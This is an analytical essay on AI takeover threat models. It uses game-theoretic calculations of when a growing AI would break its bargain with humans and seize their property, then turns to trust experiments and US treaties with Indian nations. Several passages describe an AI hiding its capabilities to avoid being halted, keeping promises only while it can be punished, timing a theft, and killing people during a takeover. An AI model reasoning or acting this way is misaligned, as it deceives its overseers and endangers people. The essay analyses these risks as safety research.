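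Mohseni works through an example in which the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. Humans halt it wastefully in 65% of the situations tested if it doesn't care about them, and in 86% if α, which measures how much it cares, is 0.8. The rate is higher because an AI that cares more offers better terms in the first period, which gives humans more to lose by letting it grow. But wasteful halts become less common at an α of 0.99 and disappear at 0.998. If the AI could bind itself in advance to a later share, humans would never halt it when both sides could gain by continuing. Mohseni argues that people should build such a commitment device while they can still halt the AI, because later they would have to negotiate for it from a weaker position.

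Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the trap of rising power because it benefits both sides. Mohseni's result gives a reason to doubt this, since a larger total is enough for peace only if humans expect to receive some of the increase.

Halting also requires people to know how capable the AI is. If they halt every AI that appears highly capable, even an AI that wishes them well may hide its abilities to avoid being halted. In a simple version of this game, Mohseni finds that all highly capable AIs hide their abilities if doing so sacrifices little and such AIs are rare enough that humans don't halt every AI. People then can't infer from concealment whether an AI is hostile. If they halt AIs based on capability alone, they could therefore be unable to tell when to halt one.

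The prospect of being shut down also weakens the AI's reason to keep its bargain. Suppose humans contribute the same amount each year and the AI's discount rate is 5%, so their future contributions are worth 20 times the yearly amount to the AI. If the AI sees a 10% chance each year that humans will shut it down whatever it does, that multiple falls to about 7. Human caution can thus increase the danger that prompted it, unless humans can convince the AI that they will shut it down only if it misbehaves.

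### What the models hold constant

Each of these works leaves out a different effect of growth.

| Work | What it holds constant | What growth could change |
|---|---|---|
| *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* | The haul from theft and the yearly takings | A higher return favours theft, while growing takings favour taxation |
| Salib and Goldstein | The payoffs from war and from each trade | War may become more profitable for the AI, and it may need fewer trades |
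| Mohseni | The stock of resources, with no discounting inside an agreement | The AI may stop needing humans, and a fixed threat covers less of its output |
| Goldstein | The size of what the two sides are fighting over | Humans have more to lose by waiting |

The discount rate matters a great deal in the zinc model but not at all in Mohseni's condition for a deal, because the AI takes different things in the two models. In the zinc model it seizes a stock that it can invest elsewhere, so a 30% return makes early theft attractive. In Mohseni's model it takes over resources that produce something each year, and loses human help that was also worth something each year. However much the AI discounts the future, it has no reason to act until the resources are worth more to it than the help.

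Suppose human help accounts for half of an AI's output, and the AI leaves humans a tenth of all resources, which it could take at any time without a fight. If its dependence on people falls by 5% a year, it gains by keeping the bargain for about 31 years, compared with about 7 years if its dependence falls by 20% a year. The growth rate of its economy doesn't affect this calculation, so a fast boom shortens the bargain only if it also makes the AI less dependent on people sooner, or if the AI could use what it seized to grow faster still.

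## Whether the temptation peaks early or fades

Writers on AI disagree about whether an AI that no longer depends on people would bother to rob them once their property was trivial next to its own wealth. Most compare robbing people now with never robbing them, but an AI could also wait and rob them later.

### Too little to steal

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that most AIs, whatever their goals, would do better by trading with people than by fighting them. An AI that wants only paperclips can earn money and buy them if the law lets it own property. If it steals instead, people may shut it down, and then it gets no more paperclips.

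This depends on people being able to shut the AI down. In the discussion under his post, Barnett considers what happens once they can't. He expects harming people would become easier for AIs but also less useful, because people with little influence are rarely in the way. He compares such people to hunter-gatherers, who almost never stop anyone else from getting what they want. If they controlled the major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them. He admits that humans kill wild animals without meaning to when they clear forests. But he thinks people would fare better among AIs than animals do among people, partly because people can negotiate and might upgrade themselves to keep up.

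A commenter on the post replies that bargaining would give people less and less, because as the AIs get stronger, war becomes less risky for them and people have less to offer by staying alive. Eventually the AIs might offer people only a painless death in return for not resisting, and people would still prefer that to a war.

Yudkowsky's simpler objection is that a superintelligence with no wish to keep people alive has no reason to give up even a tiny amount of energy for them. Suppose it surrounds the Sun with solar panels. Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, like someone with a billion dollars losing 45 cents. Yudkowsky agrees that this is tiny, but the AI would still have slightly more energy without the gap.

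In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, makes a similar point about the energy in plants and animals. That energy is much less than the Sun's, but an AI could take both, and it would gain from harvesting the biosphere if it got more energy than it used. Soares also gives a motive unrelated to wealth. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first, and he thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of people than to watch them all. A commenter on his post replies that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with what people need to stay alive.

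Mohseni agrees that growth makes people cheap to satisfy, but points out that this gives an indifferent AI no reason to satisfy them. Technology can also reduce the land, food and energy that a person needs only up to a point. And some people want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably, which doesn't get cheaper as the AI gets richer. In Mohseni's model, if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, such people end up better off than before AI only if the weight it puts on their welfare is at least

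ρg/(ρg + c).

Here c is the weight people put on control, ρ is the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and g is how well the AI is achieving its own goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. If c is 0.2, ρ is 0.5 and g is 1, the AI needs a weight of at least 0.71, however productive it is.

### What the prize has to outweigh

Human property can be a negligible part of an AI's wealth and still be worth stealing. The AI gains from theft if human holdings, D, exceed the contributions it would lose plus the cost of breach, K. Its own wealth isn't part of the comparison. An AI that owns a million gains 20 by seizing property worth 100 if it loses 80 in contributions and fighting. An AI that owns 200 loses 20 by the same theft if those losses come to 120.

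We can also measure the prize in time. Suppose an AI has wealth of 1,000, growing by 30% a year. If it seizes another 100, it reaches every later level of wealth about four months sooner. If it already has 100,000, seizing 100 puts it less than a day and a half ahead. An AI that loses nothing by the theft would still take this small advantage.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) combines all the costs of confronting humans into one number, C. In its model, an AI that confronts humans always wins and incurs C once. The AI counts as aligned if C is larger than anything it could gain. For an AI that doesn't mind harming people, C is an ordinary cost, so if the possible gain keeps growing, it may eventually exceed C.

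A promise would add to K if the AI disliked breaking its word, as many people do. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against relying on this. Our ancestors dealt repeatedly with the same partners, so they benefited from a reputation for honesty. Evolution gave them a general dislike of cheating, which was easier to produce than an instinct for when reputation matters. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give an AI the same dislike. An AI could keep its word only when doing so was useful, and it would then have no practical reason to keep it once people could no longer punish it.

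They also consider an AI that sincerely commits to a deal while people can still shut it down. People can't tell whether the commitment will survive when the AI becomes a superintelligence, and the AI itself might be wrong about this. If people could tell, they could release only AIs that would keep the deal. Since they can't, a superintelligence can conclude that they would have released it whether or not it would keep the deal, so it gains nothing by keeping it. Researchers at MIRI, where both writers work, have designed programs that read each other's code and cooperate only with programs they can prove will cooperate in return. Two superintelligences might be able to do something similar, but people can't read an AI's mind well enough to do this.

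### Now, later or never

An AI that would gain by breaking its bargain today may gain more by waiting, like the opportunists who stay honest until the stakes are high. By putting off a theft for a year, it collects another year's contribution, B, and the property it plans to seize grows in the meantime. But it gives up a year's return on that property. If g now stands for the growth rate of human holdings and K is zero, the AI should wait as long as

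B > (r − g) × D.

Suppose people contribute 5 a year to the AI and own property whose value to the AI starts at 10 and grows by 20% a year. The AI earns 30% a year on its investments. It can take the property at any time without a fight, but the contributions then stop. People don't foresee the theft, so they don't hide their property or stop contributing beforehand. All rates compound continuously.

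Future contributions are always worth 5/0.30 = 16.7 to this AI. Human property passes that value after 2.6 years, and from then on the AI would rather seize it at once than never seize it. But the AI gains most by waiting until year 8, when the property is worth 50. At that point, another year's delay brings in 5 in contributions and 10 in growth, which equals the 15 the AI would earn by investing the property itself. At the start, a plan to steal in year 8 is worth 19.6 to the AI, compared with 17.3 for a theft in year 3, 18.7 for one in year 15, and 16.7 for keeping the bargain forever.

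The table shows how both dates change with the growth rate of human property.

| Growth of human holdings | Date when stealing now first beats never stealing | Best date to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Year 5.1 | Year 9.2 |
| 20% | Year 2.6 | Year 8.0 |
| 28% | Year 1.8 | Year 11.5 |
| 30% | Year 1.7 | None while the growth lasts |

When human property grows faster, the AI has a reason to rob people sooner, but it may wait longer before doing so. In the last row, their property grows as fast as anything the AI could invest in, so the AI lets them keep it and collects their contributions as well. If that growth suddenly stops when the property is worth more than 16.7, and the AI can still earn 30% elsewhere, it seizes the property at once.

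The temptation can also grow because people become less useful. Suppose their property stays at 10 while their contribution starts at 5 and falls by 10% a year. At a 30% return, the AI breaches once the contribution drops below 3, after 5.1 years. At a 5% return, it would wait 23 years. In this case a boom in the AI's economy does bring the breach forward.

A cost of breach gives the AI another reason to delay, because it would rather pay that cost later. With fixed holdings, it waits as long as

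B > r × (D − K).

If K is 9, the AI gains only 1 from the theft, so it waits until year 28, when the yearly contribution has fallen to 0.3. If K is 10 or more, it never steals. A contribution that fades away can only postpone the theft, so K must be at least as large as the prize to prevent it permanently.

All these dates change if people see the theft coming. In the first example, suppose they expect it in year 8 and can put their property out of the AI's reach in year 7. An AI that knows this will steal before year 7, and if people plan to act in year 6, it will steal before then. The theft moves no earlier than year 2.6, because until then the AI would rather let people protect their property and keep receiving their contributions. People who can protect their property this way therefore need to do it while the AI still prefers the bargain to the theft.

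### What makes the peak early or late

The temptation keeps rising if the value of human property grows faster than the strength of whatever protects it. *AGI & War*, a blog post, gives a reason to expect this. Today most of the value of production goes to workers, so a conqueror who kills a country's inhabitants destroys most of what makes it valuable. The United States could probably conquer Mexico, but it gains more by trading with Mexicans than it would by taking their land and minerals. Once AIs can do the work cheaply, human income will come from property, which is much easier to steal than labour. A conqueror could also replace the inhabitants with copies of its own AIs and trade with them.

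The temptation peaks early if human property is becoming less valuable to the AI. Suppose people own chips worth 20 to it, and the chips lose 10% of their value each year because the AI keeps designing better ones. People also contribute 5 a year, and the AI earns 30% a year. The AI has no reason to plan a later theft because the chips keep losing value, so it either steals now or never does. At first it gains by stealing, because the chips are worth more than the future contributions it would lose, which are worth 16.7 today. If something holds it back for two years, it no longer wants to steal, because the chips are then worth only 16.2.

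The end of a boom can have a similar effect. Suppose human property stays at 20 and the contribution at 5, while the AI can earn 30% a year for the next twenty years and 5% after that. For about the first nine years, the AI gains by seizing the property and investing it. After that, the end of the boom is close enough that future contributions are worth more to the AI than the property.

In a reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two other early dangers. AIs might fight one another, and one that grew a few days faster could end up with a much larger share of all resources, even if its speed barely changed the total. Such an AI might take what people own to win. A weak AI might also kill many people during a takeover because it couldn't otherwise rule them out as a threat. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%.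 Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

In both of Christiano's cases, people are in danger because the AI's position is insecure. An AI that had defeated its rivals and had nothing to fear from humans would gain much less by robbing them.

### When a breach might fail

In these calculations, the AI can always take what it wants. Suppose instead that a theft succeeds with probability p, and that if it fails the AI loses everything it owns, A. If V is the value of the contributions that end either way, breaking the bargain now beats never breaking it when

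p × D > (1 − p) × A + V.

Suppose human property stays at 100 while the AI's wealth starts at 100 and grows by 30% a year. The value of future contributions starts at 50 and falls by 10% a year. The chance of failure drops from 90% to 1% over the first ten years and then stays there.

| Year | AI's wealth | Chance of failure | Expected haul | Expected loss of its own wealth | Contributions lost | Net gain from a breach |
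|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 10 | 90 | 50 | −130 |
| 5 | 371 | 20% | 80 | 74 | 30 | −24 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 1% | 99 | 14 | 17 | 68 |
| 15 | 5,119 | 1% | 99 | 51 | 10 | 38 |
| 20 | 19,005 | 1% | 99 | 190 | 6 | −97 |

At first the AI is too weak to risk a theft. By year 10 it is strong enough to be almost sure to succeed and still poor enough to risk everything for another 100. By year 20 it has so much to lose that even a 1% chance of failure outweighs the gain.

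The temptation fades only because the chance that betrayal fails stops falling. If that chance kept falling by more than about 23% a year, it would shrink faster than the AI's wealth grows, and the expected loss would fall every year. I doubt people could keep even a 1% chance of defeating an AI that was becoming hundreds of times richer.

An AI that planned ahead would break its bargain when the temptation was greatest, which, of the years in the table, is year 10. The later fall in temptation helps people only if something else stops the AI at that peak.

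An AI that still faces a small risk of failure might offer a deal instead of fighting. *Agenda*, a research proposal on infrastructure for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes one that could almost certainly take over but, to avoid the small chance of failure, asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves people the rest. If a failed takeover would lose it everything, the AI does better with this deal than by fighting whenever the chance of failure is above 0.1%. But once it had secured its 99.9%, that risk might be gone, and people would need some other way to keep their 0.1%.

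### Costs that grow with the AI

In the last row of the table, people are safer because the AI would be risking a large fortune for a small prize. Any cost that takes a fixed fraction of the AI's wealth has the same effect. If a breach would lose the AI a fraction f of its wealth, and nothing else, it stops paying when

f > D/A.

The right side is the value of human property relative to the AI's wealth. So a shrinking human share makes people safer if what the AI would lose by robbing them grows with its wealth.

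For example, suppose the AI starts with 1,000 and grows by 30% a year, while human property stays at 100. If robbing people would cost the AI 1% of its wealth, it would gain by robbing them for about the first 9 years, but lose by it after that. With a cost of 0.1%, that period lasts about 18 years, and with a cost of one part in a million, about 44.

An AI that cares even slightly about people might lose something it values by killing them. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thinks keeping Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by something like a month. Because the AI would gain so little, even a very weak preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, could decide what it does. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most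 societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment or on respecting gods they don't really believe in. He argues that minds usually form their preferences in messy ways, so an AI may well care a little about the civilisation that created it.

Christiano compares what an AI would gain by breaking its bargain with everything it could eventually own. A superintelligence without rivals might do the same, because it would eventually get nearly all of those resources. If it cared even very slightly about people, that could be enough to protect them from the first day, rather than only after 44 years. An AI in a race with others couldn't count on getting those resources, because a month's delay might make it lose.

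Soares thinks making a superintelligence care a little about humans would be almost as hard as giving it the right goals altogether. He also warns that an AI with some concern for "something kinda like humans" might replace us with a version it liked better. People sometimes want to preserve nature but change it to suit their tastes, and an AI could treat humanity the same way.

Other AIs might also punish a breach. Suppose half of an AI's wealth depends on trade with other AIs, and there is a 2% chance that they would stop trading with it if it robbed humans. Its expected loss from robbing them is 1% of its wealth, which in the example above is enough to protect people after about nine years. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025), which contains the zinc model, relies instead on people being able to flee to a rival AI, which doesn't help once no AI needs them.

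Barnett suggests that AIs would have their own reason to protect weaker parties. People look after the old partly because they expect to be old themselves, and an AI may expect newer AIs to surpass it. Rapid progress might strengthen this reason, since each AI would expect to be overtaken sooner. The commenter who disagreed with him doubts that such a norm would hold among AIs that don't care about it for its own sake. Those AIs would need to enforce it by power, and they could agree to leave humans out, like the AIs thezvi describes. A superintelligence without rivals would have to worry only about AIs it might meet later.

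An AI might also spare people because it suspects it is living in a simulation that its makers, or some other powerful civilisation, built to test how it treats the weak. Suppose it thinks there is a one in ten thousand chance of this, and that it would lose everything if it failed the test. In the example above, this risk is enough to deter it after about 26 years, when it has a million to lose and people still own only 100.

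*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed it briefly in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". Soares has argued that people can't trick a superintelligence into submitting this way. One difficulty is that the AI would have to think testers who reward kindness are more likely than testers who reward something else. It may also get better at recognising a test as it becomes more capable. If its suspicion that it is being tested falls by a quarter each year while its wealth grows by 30%, its expected loss shrinks by about 2.5% a year, so the fear never becomes strong enough to protect humans.

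## Laboratory experiments with changing stakes

The calculations so far assume that players know what each choice is worth and always take the better one. Economists have tested some of the same ideas in experiments where students play for small sums. These experiments can show whether moving the stakes into the future makes people cooperate now, and whether good behaviour at low stakes predicts good behaviour at high ones, though students are poor stand-ins for a superintelligence.

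### Splitting the stakes between two rounds

In *Building rational cooperation* (2006), Andreoni and Samuelson had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players earn the most in total by cooperating, but each earns more for herself by defecting. If the stake is x, each player either takes x tokens for herself or gives 3x to her partner. Each gets 3x if both give and x if both take. If only one gives, she gets nothing and her partner gets 4x.

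Each pair played a game of two rounds, with stakes that added up to 10. A computer split the stakes between the rounds at random, anywhere from all 10 in the first to all 10 in the second. Each student played 20 games, each with a new partner, which made 1,100 in total.

Players who care only about money never give. They have no reason to give in the known last round, and since nobody will give then, they have no reason to give earlier either. But some people like to cooperate, and Andreoni and Samuelson assume they like it more when their partner is likely to cooperate too. If so, a player can give in the first round to encourage her partner to give in the second.

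The table shows how often students gave at different splits and how much each pair earned on average. A pair earned 20 tokens if nobody ever gave, and could earn up to 60.

| Share of the stakes in the second round | Gave in the first round | Gave in the second round | Tokens per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
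| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 80% | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Students cooperated most in the first round when 90% of the stakes came in the second. With both rounds counted equally, cooperation was highest when the second round held 80% of the stakes, and students then cooperated in 45% of their choices. But they earned the most with 60% in the second round, because at more extreme splits they mostly cooperated when little money was at stake. Using all the data, Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that the best split leaves about 65% of the stakes for the second round, nearly twice as much as in the first.

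When almost all of the stakes are in later rounds, a player gives up little by cooperating early, so early cooperation is weak evidence that she will cooperate later. A selfish player who gives in the first of two rounds loses that round's stake, but gains three times the second stake if this persuades her partner to give in the second round. If the stakes are split evenly, she gains on average from pretending to be cooperative when it raises her partner's chance of giving by more than 33 percentage points. This threshold falls to 22 points when 60% of the stakes are in the second round, and to less than 4 points when 90% are.

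Many players seem to have been pretending, or at least to have changed their minds. In games with something at stake in both rounds, 232 pairs cooperated fully in the first round, but only 26 of them did so again in the second. In 79 pairs one partner betrayed the other, and in 127 both defected. Everyone knew the second round was the last, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the larger stakes. Still, one round of cooperation was weak evidence of what a partner would do next.

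### Larger stakes or a shorter future

The same data help separate the effect of the current stake from the effect of future stakes. In a round worth 4 tokens, students gave 55% of the time when it came first, with 6 tokens still to play for, and 22% of the time when it came last, with nothing left. For a round worth 2 tokens, the figures were 76% and 27%.

This difference nearly disappeared when most of the stakes were in the current round. With 8 tokens at stake, students gave 16% of the time in the first round and 14% in the second. A future worth 2 tokens couldn't make up for giving away 8 now. That fits the theory of cartels that can foresee changes in demand. The comparison is imperfect because players in the second round had also seen how their partner behaved in the first.

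No rounds followed the second, so students had no future gains to protect, but they still gave less often as the stakes rose, from 38% of the time with 1 token at stake to 8% with 9. People seemed more willing to be generous when they had to give up less. Andreoni and Samuelson's model doesn't predict this, because it assumes that multiplying every payoff in a single game by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged, much as the growth-adjusted test gives the same answer when holdings and contributions grow together.

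Andreoni and Samuelson found no significant difference in behaviour between the two sessions that paid two cents a token and the three that paid six. Students in the two-cent sessions also received five dollars for turning up, while the others received nothing for turning up. The students may have judged a round by its share of the whole game rather than by the money. If an AI did the same, growth that enlarged everything in proportion would leave its behaviour unchanged. But tripling a payment of two cents is weak evidence of what happens when the prize grows a thousandfold.

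The students cooperated less as they gained experience, from 34% of their choices over all 20 games to only 26% over the last ten. The split still had an effect in those last ten games, and the estimated best share for the second round rose slightly, to 68%. So the advantage of starting small wasn't just due to inexperience.

### Letting the players choose

People outside a laboratory usually have to decide for themselves how much to risk first. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson repeated the game with 66 new students and let them choose the split. Both partners submitted the split they wanted, and the computer picked one of the two at random. The partners learned which split they would play but not who had submitted it.

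Most students didn't start small in their early games, but more did so in later ones. In the two sessions of 20 games, 61% of students put an average of more than half the stakes in the first round during their first six games. In the last six games, 36% did so, and 54% started small. In a single session of 40 games, the share starting small rose from 45% to 64%.

They learned slowly. The average share reserved for the second round rose from about 46% to 56% over 20 games, and from 50% to 62% over 40 games in the longer session, which had only 22 students. These trends are statistically significant, but many of the comparisons between groups aren't. The most profitable split was about the same as when the computer chose.

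In the last ten of 20 games, pairs of students who chose their own splits earned about 2.5 tokens more than pairs with random splits, a gain of about 10%. In the first ten games, the difference was only 0.09 tokens, according to the 2016 working paper by Andreoni and colleagues. The gain over all 20 games isn't statistically significant.

Part of the later gain came from avoiding bad splits. But pairs who played a fairly even split, with 40% to 60% of the stakes in the second round, earned about 19% more in the last ten games if a player had chosen it than if the computer had. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that players learned something about their partner from the choice. A student who asked for 60% and then had to play 50% knew that her partner had asked for 50%. A student whose own request was used learned much less.

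The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When both partners asked for extreme splits, students who could see their partner's choice were 11 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round than students whose own choice the computer had used. When both asked for fairly even splits, seeing the partner's choice made no difference over the whole experiment. In the last ten games, it seemed to raise cooperation by 22 percentage points, but that estimate is only marginally significant.

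The terms an AI proposes could similarly help humans judge whether to trust it, but only if untrustworthy AIs don't think to propose the same terms as trustworthy ones. An AI that asked for control of the power grid on the first day would probably alarm people more than one that asked for a small trial. In the theory behind the experiment, however, every type of player can choose the same profitable split, and then the choice reveals nothing. A superintelligence would be much better than a student at working out which request looked reassuring.

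Cooperation might also become a habit. Students who had cooperated in both rounds of one game were 23 to 30 percentage points more likely to do the same in the next. But people who are cooperative by nature would do this even without a habit. To separate habit from disposition, the working paper looks at students whose previous split happened to make cooperation easier. The estimates suggest a strong habit when players chose the splits and no clear one when the computer did, but these estimates are too imprecise to rely on. Even if people do form such a habit, that wouldn't show that an AI would.

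### When starting small gets in the way

In the two-round game, students did better by starting small than by starting large. They might have done better still by trusting each other fully from the start, if enough of them were trustworthy. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) tested this in *Building trust*, using a game with no fixed end played by 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz.

The game is a version of the trust game described earlier, except that the first player, the sender, can choose how far to trust the second, the receiver. Betraying the sender is called defaulting. The payoffs in a round of the main version were as follows.

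| Sender's choice | If the receiver honours it | If the receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | Sender 24, receiver 15 | Sender 24, receiver 15 |
| Low trust | Sender 32, receiver 22 | Sender 20, receiver 42 |
| Medium trust | Sender 44, receiver 36 | Sender 12, receiver 72 |
| High trust | Sender 56, receiver 42 | Sender 0, receiver 80 |

After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing, and the receiver's payoffs shrank by a third. A receiver therefore valued the next round half as much as the current one, like an investor who can double his money every round. One of the eight receivers in each session was a computer that always honoured trust.

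With these payoffs, a selfish receiver should honour low trust if he expects medium trust next. If he defaults at once and the sender never trusts him again, he gets 42 now and later payoffs worth 15, or 57 in total. If he waits one round and then defaults on medium trust, he gets 65.5. To give him a reason to default earlier, the sender has to make the next step uncertain. In Kartal and colleagues' equilibrium, after the receiver honours low trust, the sender repeats low trust about four times in five, which makes the selfish receiver indifferent between defaulting now and waiting. The game lets experimenters study the earlier problem of stakes that rise too fast with student players.

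Depending on the payoffs, between 54% and 69% of senders began cautiously, choosing low trust in the first round. In the main version, human receivers honoured low trust 59% of the time but high trust only 24%.

Kartal and colleagues then compared this game with one in which senders could choose only high trust or none. They ran both games in four versions. One made defaults worse for the sender, another made honoured trust less profitable for her, and the last combined those lower profits with three computers that always defaulted. The second column below shows the fraction of human receivers who would have to be reliable for full trust to be profitable. The other columns show how much of the possible joint gain from trust the players achieved.

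| Version | Reliable humans needed | Gain when small steps are possible | Gain when trust is all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 4% | 33% | 46% |
| Worse defaults | 15% | 27% | 31% |
| Lower profits | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Lower profits, three computers that always default | 42% | 13% | 1% |

In the main version, the option of starting small lowered the two players' combined payoff. Full trust was a reasonable gamble, so many senders took it when they had no smaller step available. When they did, they trusted little in the early rounds and missed out on gains. Receivers also tended to be more trustworthy in the all-or-nothing game. The result reversed in the version with the most defaulters, where few senders dared to trust fully and smaller steps made some cooperation possible. The differences in the two middle versions weren't statistically significant.

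Even in the version where small steps helped most, senders benefited only modestly. When trust was all or nothing, they averaged about 22.4 per round, less than the 24 they could have had by never trusting anyone. With small steps available, they averaged about 23.9, so they avoided most of that loss but made no profit. The gains went to the receivers, many of whom eventually defaulted.

Humans dealing with a superintelligence would probably be closer to this last version than to the main one. For example, if a default on high trust left the sender with −1,000 instead of 0 and the other payoffs stayed the same, about 89% of all receivers would have to be reliable for full trust to be worthwhile, compared with 16% in the main version. When a betrayal can do that much damage, the gains people miss by moving slowly matter much less.

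### Relationships with an end in sight

Starting small may also work badly when the time left in a relationship is shrinking. Kartal and colleagues cite an experiment by Brown and co-authors (2004), in which employers and workers dealt with each other for a limited number of periods. The successful pairs had high wages and high effort from the beginning, rather than building up slowly. Kartal and colleagues explain that the relationship is worth less as fewer periods remain, so a player has less reason to keep raising the stakes.

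This seems to conflict with the two-round game, which also had a known end but rewarded starting small. One likely reason is that the players there couldn't change the second stake after seeing the first round. The larger prize was certain to be offered, so it could motivate them from the start. But an employer who plans to raise wages later can change her mind, and a worker who expects that has less reason to work hard now.

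Humans whose usefulness to an AI is shrinking would be in a similar position to the employer. The deferred rewards discussed earlier would motivate the AI only if they were as certain to arrive as the students' second stake. If people can't make them that certain, they may do better by offering the AI more at the beginning, while their contribution is still valuable. The experiments don't directly test the choice between early and deferred rewards.

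### Growth and unequal strength

The students played for changing stakes, but not in a growing economy. In Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment, the stakes of the two rounds always added up to 10, so raising the second meant lowering the first. Players also couldn't invest tokens from the first round. Kartal and colleagues made receivers impatient, but equally impatient in every version of their experiment.

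With small changes, their game could test the effect of growth. In the main version, a selfish receiver who defaults on high trust gains 38 at once and loses 27 in each later round. He discounts at 100% per round, so the later losses have a total present value of 27, and he defaults. If he discounted at 33% per round, as the sender does, they would have a present value of 81, and he would honour the trust. He would also honour it at the original discount rate if every payoff grew by at least 17% per round. If only the payoff from defaulting grew, he would have even more reason to default. An experimenter could run these versions side by side to see whether people respond to growth as the theory predicts.

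A partner who becomes stronger would be harder to reproduce in the laboratory. In Kartal and colleagues' game, a betrayed sender loses part or all of one round's income, then can return to a safe 24 per round. If a receiver who defaulted could also take that 24 in every later round, full trust would be worthwhile only if at least 43% of receivers were reliable, instead of 16%. If the receiver could take it even from a sender who had never trusted him, refusing to trust would no longer protect her, as in the earlier example of an AI that expects to be able to take everything.

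The experiments also depend on some players being willing to cooperate at full stakes. In the two-round game, about 13% of students gave even when all 10 tokens were at stake in the first round and nothing would follow. Some of them presumably liked cooperating for its own sake, and starting small helped such people find one another. If no AI would keep its bargain at full stakes, a slow start could delay the betrayal or limit the first loss, but it could not help people find a trustworthy partner.

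## Historical cases of a stronger party outgrowing a weaker one

One party has often grown much stronger than another after the two exchanged promises, unlike students in laboratory experiments, who stay about equally strong throughout. The stronger party might then take the weaker one's property while the weaker one is still useful, when the property jumps in value, or after the weaker one has stopped mattering. The United States robbed American Indian nations at all three points. Oil-producing countries mostly seized foreign companies' fields when prices were high. British landowners lost their dominance during industrialisation without a general confiscation of their property.

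### From treaties to force in the United States

In the 1790s the United States had good reasons to buy Indian land instead of seizing it. The federal government had little money and hardly any army, and Indian nations could side with a European power against it. Under a law of 1790, only a public treaty could transfer their land. Thomas Jefferson warned in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few intruding settlers would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He thought sending troops against the intruders would be cheaper and more just. In the test's terms, the cost of breach, K, was high. Friendly nations were also useful allies, which counts towards their contribution, B.

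Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, treat the choice between fighting and negotiating as an economic one. As The American Conservative summarises their model, violence becomes more likely when fighting gets easier, for example because one side has better weapons, and bargaining becomes more likely when negotiating gets easier, for example because other tribes recognise a tribe's claim to its land. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary, they found frequent treaties and few battles before about 1830, and mostly warfare afterwards.

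Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* dates the change slightly later and links it to the army. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Until the Mexican War of the 1840s gave the country a standing army, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they looked for peaceful solutions. Afterwards, they could lobby Washington to send soldiers.

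Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers, who could buy it for 60, and a war over it would cost 300. If the settlers had to pay for the whole war, they would buy the land. If taxpayers elsewhere paid 280 of the cost, the settlers would gain 80 from the war and only 40 from the purchase, although the country as a whole would lose 200 from the war. K therefore depends on who makes the decision. A group of AIs could have the same problem if one member kept the gains from breaking a bargain and the others shared the losses.

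Counting treaties and battles only roughly measures how the United States treated its neighbours. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, but presidents and Congress kept taking land by order and statute, so later transfers without a treaty didn't necessarily involve a battle. Treaties weren't necessarily fair trades either. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, the balance of population shifted towards European Americans after 1812, and Indians under pressure from settlers and poverty rarely had any choice but to sell. Officials often obtained consent only through fraud and duress.

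Arthur Spirling's *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012) measures how harsh the terms of the agreements were. Spirling digitised almost 600 documents from 1784 to 1911, compared their wording by computer, and placed each one on a scale from mild to harsh, depending on how it dealt with land and other resources. He found little sign of a change in 1871, which historians had suggested as a possible turning point because the president then lost the power to negotiate treaties and the House of Representatives gained more say. As he explains in a later summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), the terms had turned harsher in the 1820s, when the United States was growing stronger and the tribes weaker.

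The terms therefore worsened before battles became common. A stronger party can profit from its strength without breaking off a bargain, by first demanding better terms. Spirling's scale records what the documents required, not what the land was worth or whether the government kept its side. Wood (1992) examined land prices in *The elasticity of force* and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for land.

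### When treaty land became more valuable

In the 1830s, the United States pressed some Native nations much harder than others. Military strength doesn't explain the difference, because they all faced the same federal government. In Georgia, the Cherokees had productive farms, and prospectors found gold on part of their territory around 1830. In 1835 a group of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up the land, although the Cherokee Nation rejected it as invalid. The army then marched the people who had stayed to what is now Oklahoma. In Michigan, officials were also encouraging Native communities to move west by 1838, but most refused, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. The likeliest reason for the difference is that fewer settlers wanted land in Michigan, so the value of what the government could take, D, was much lower there.

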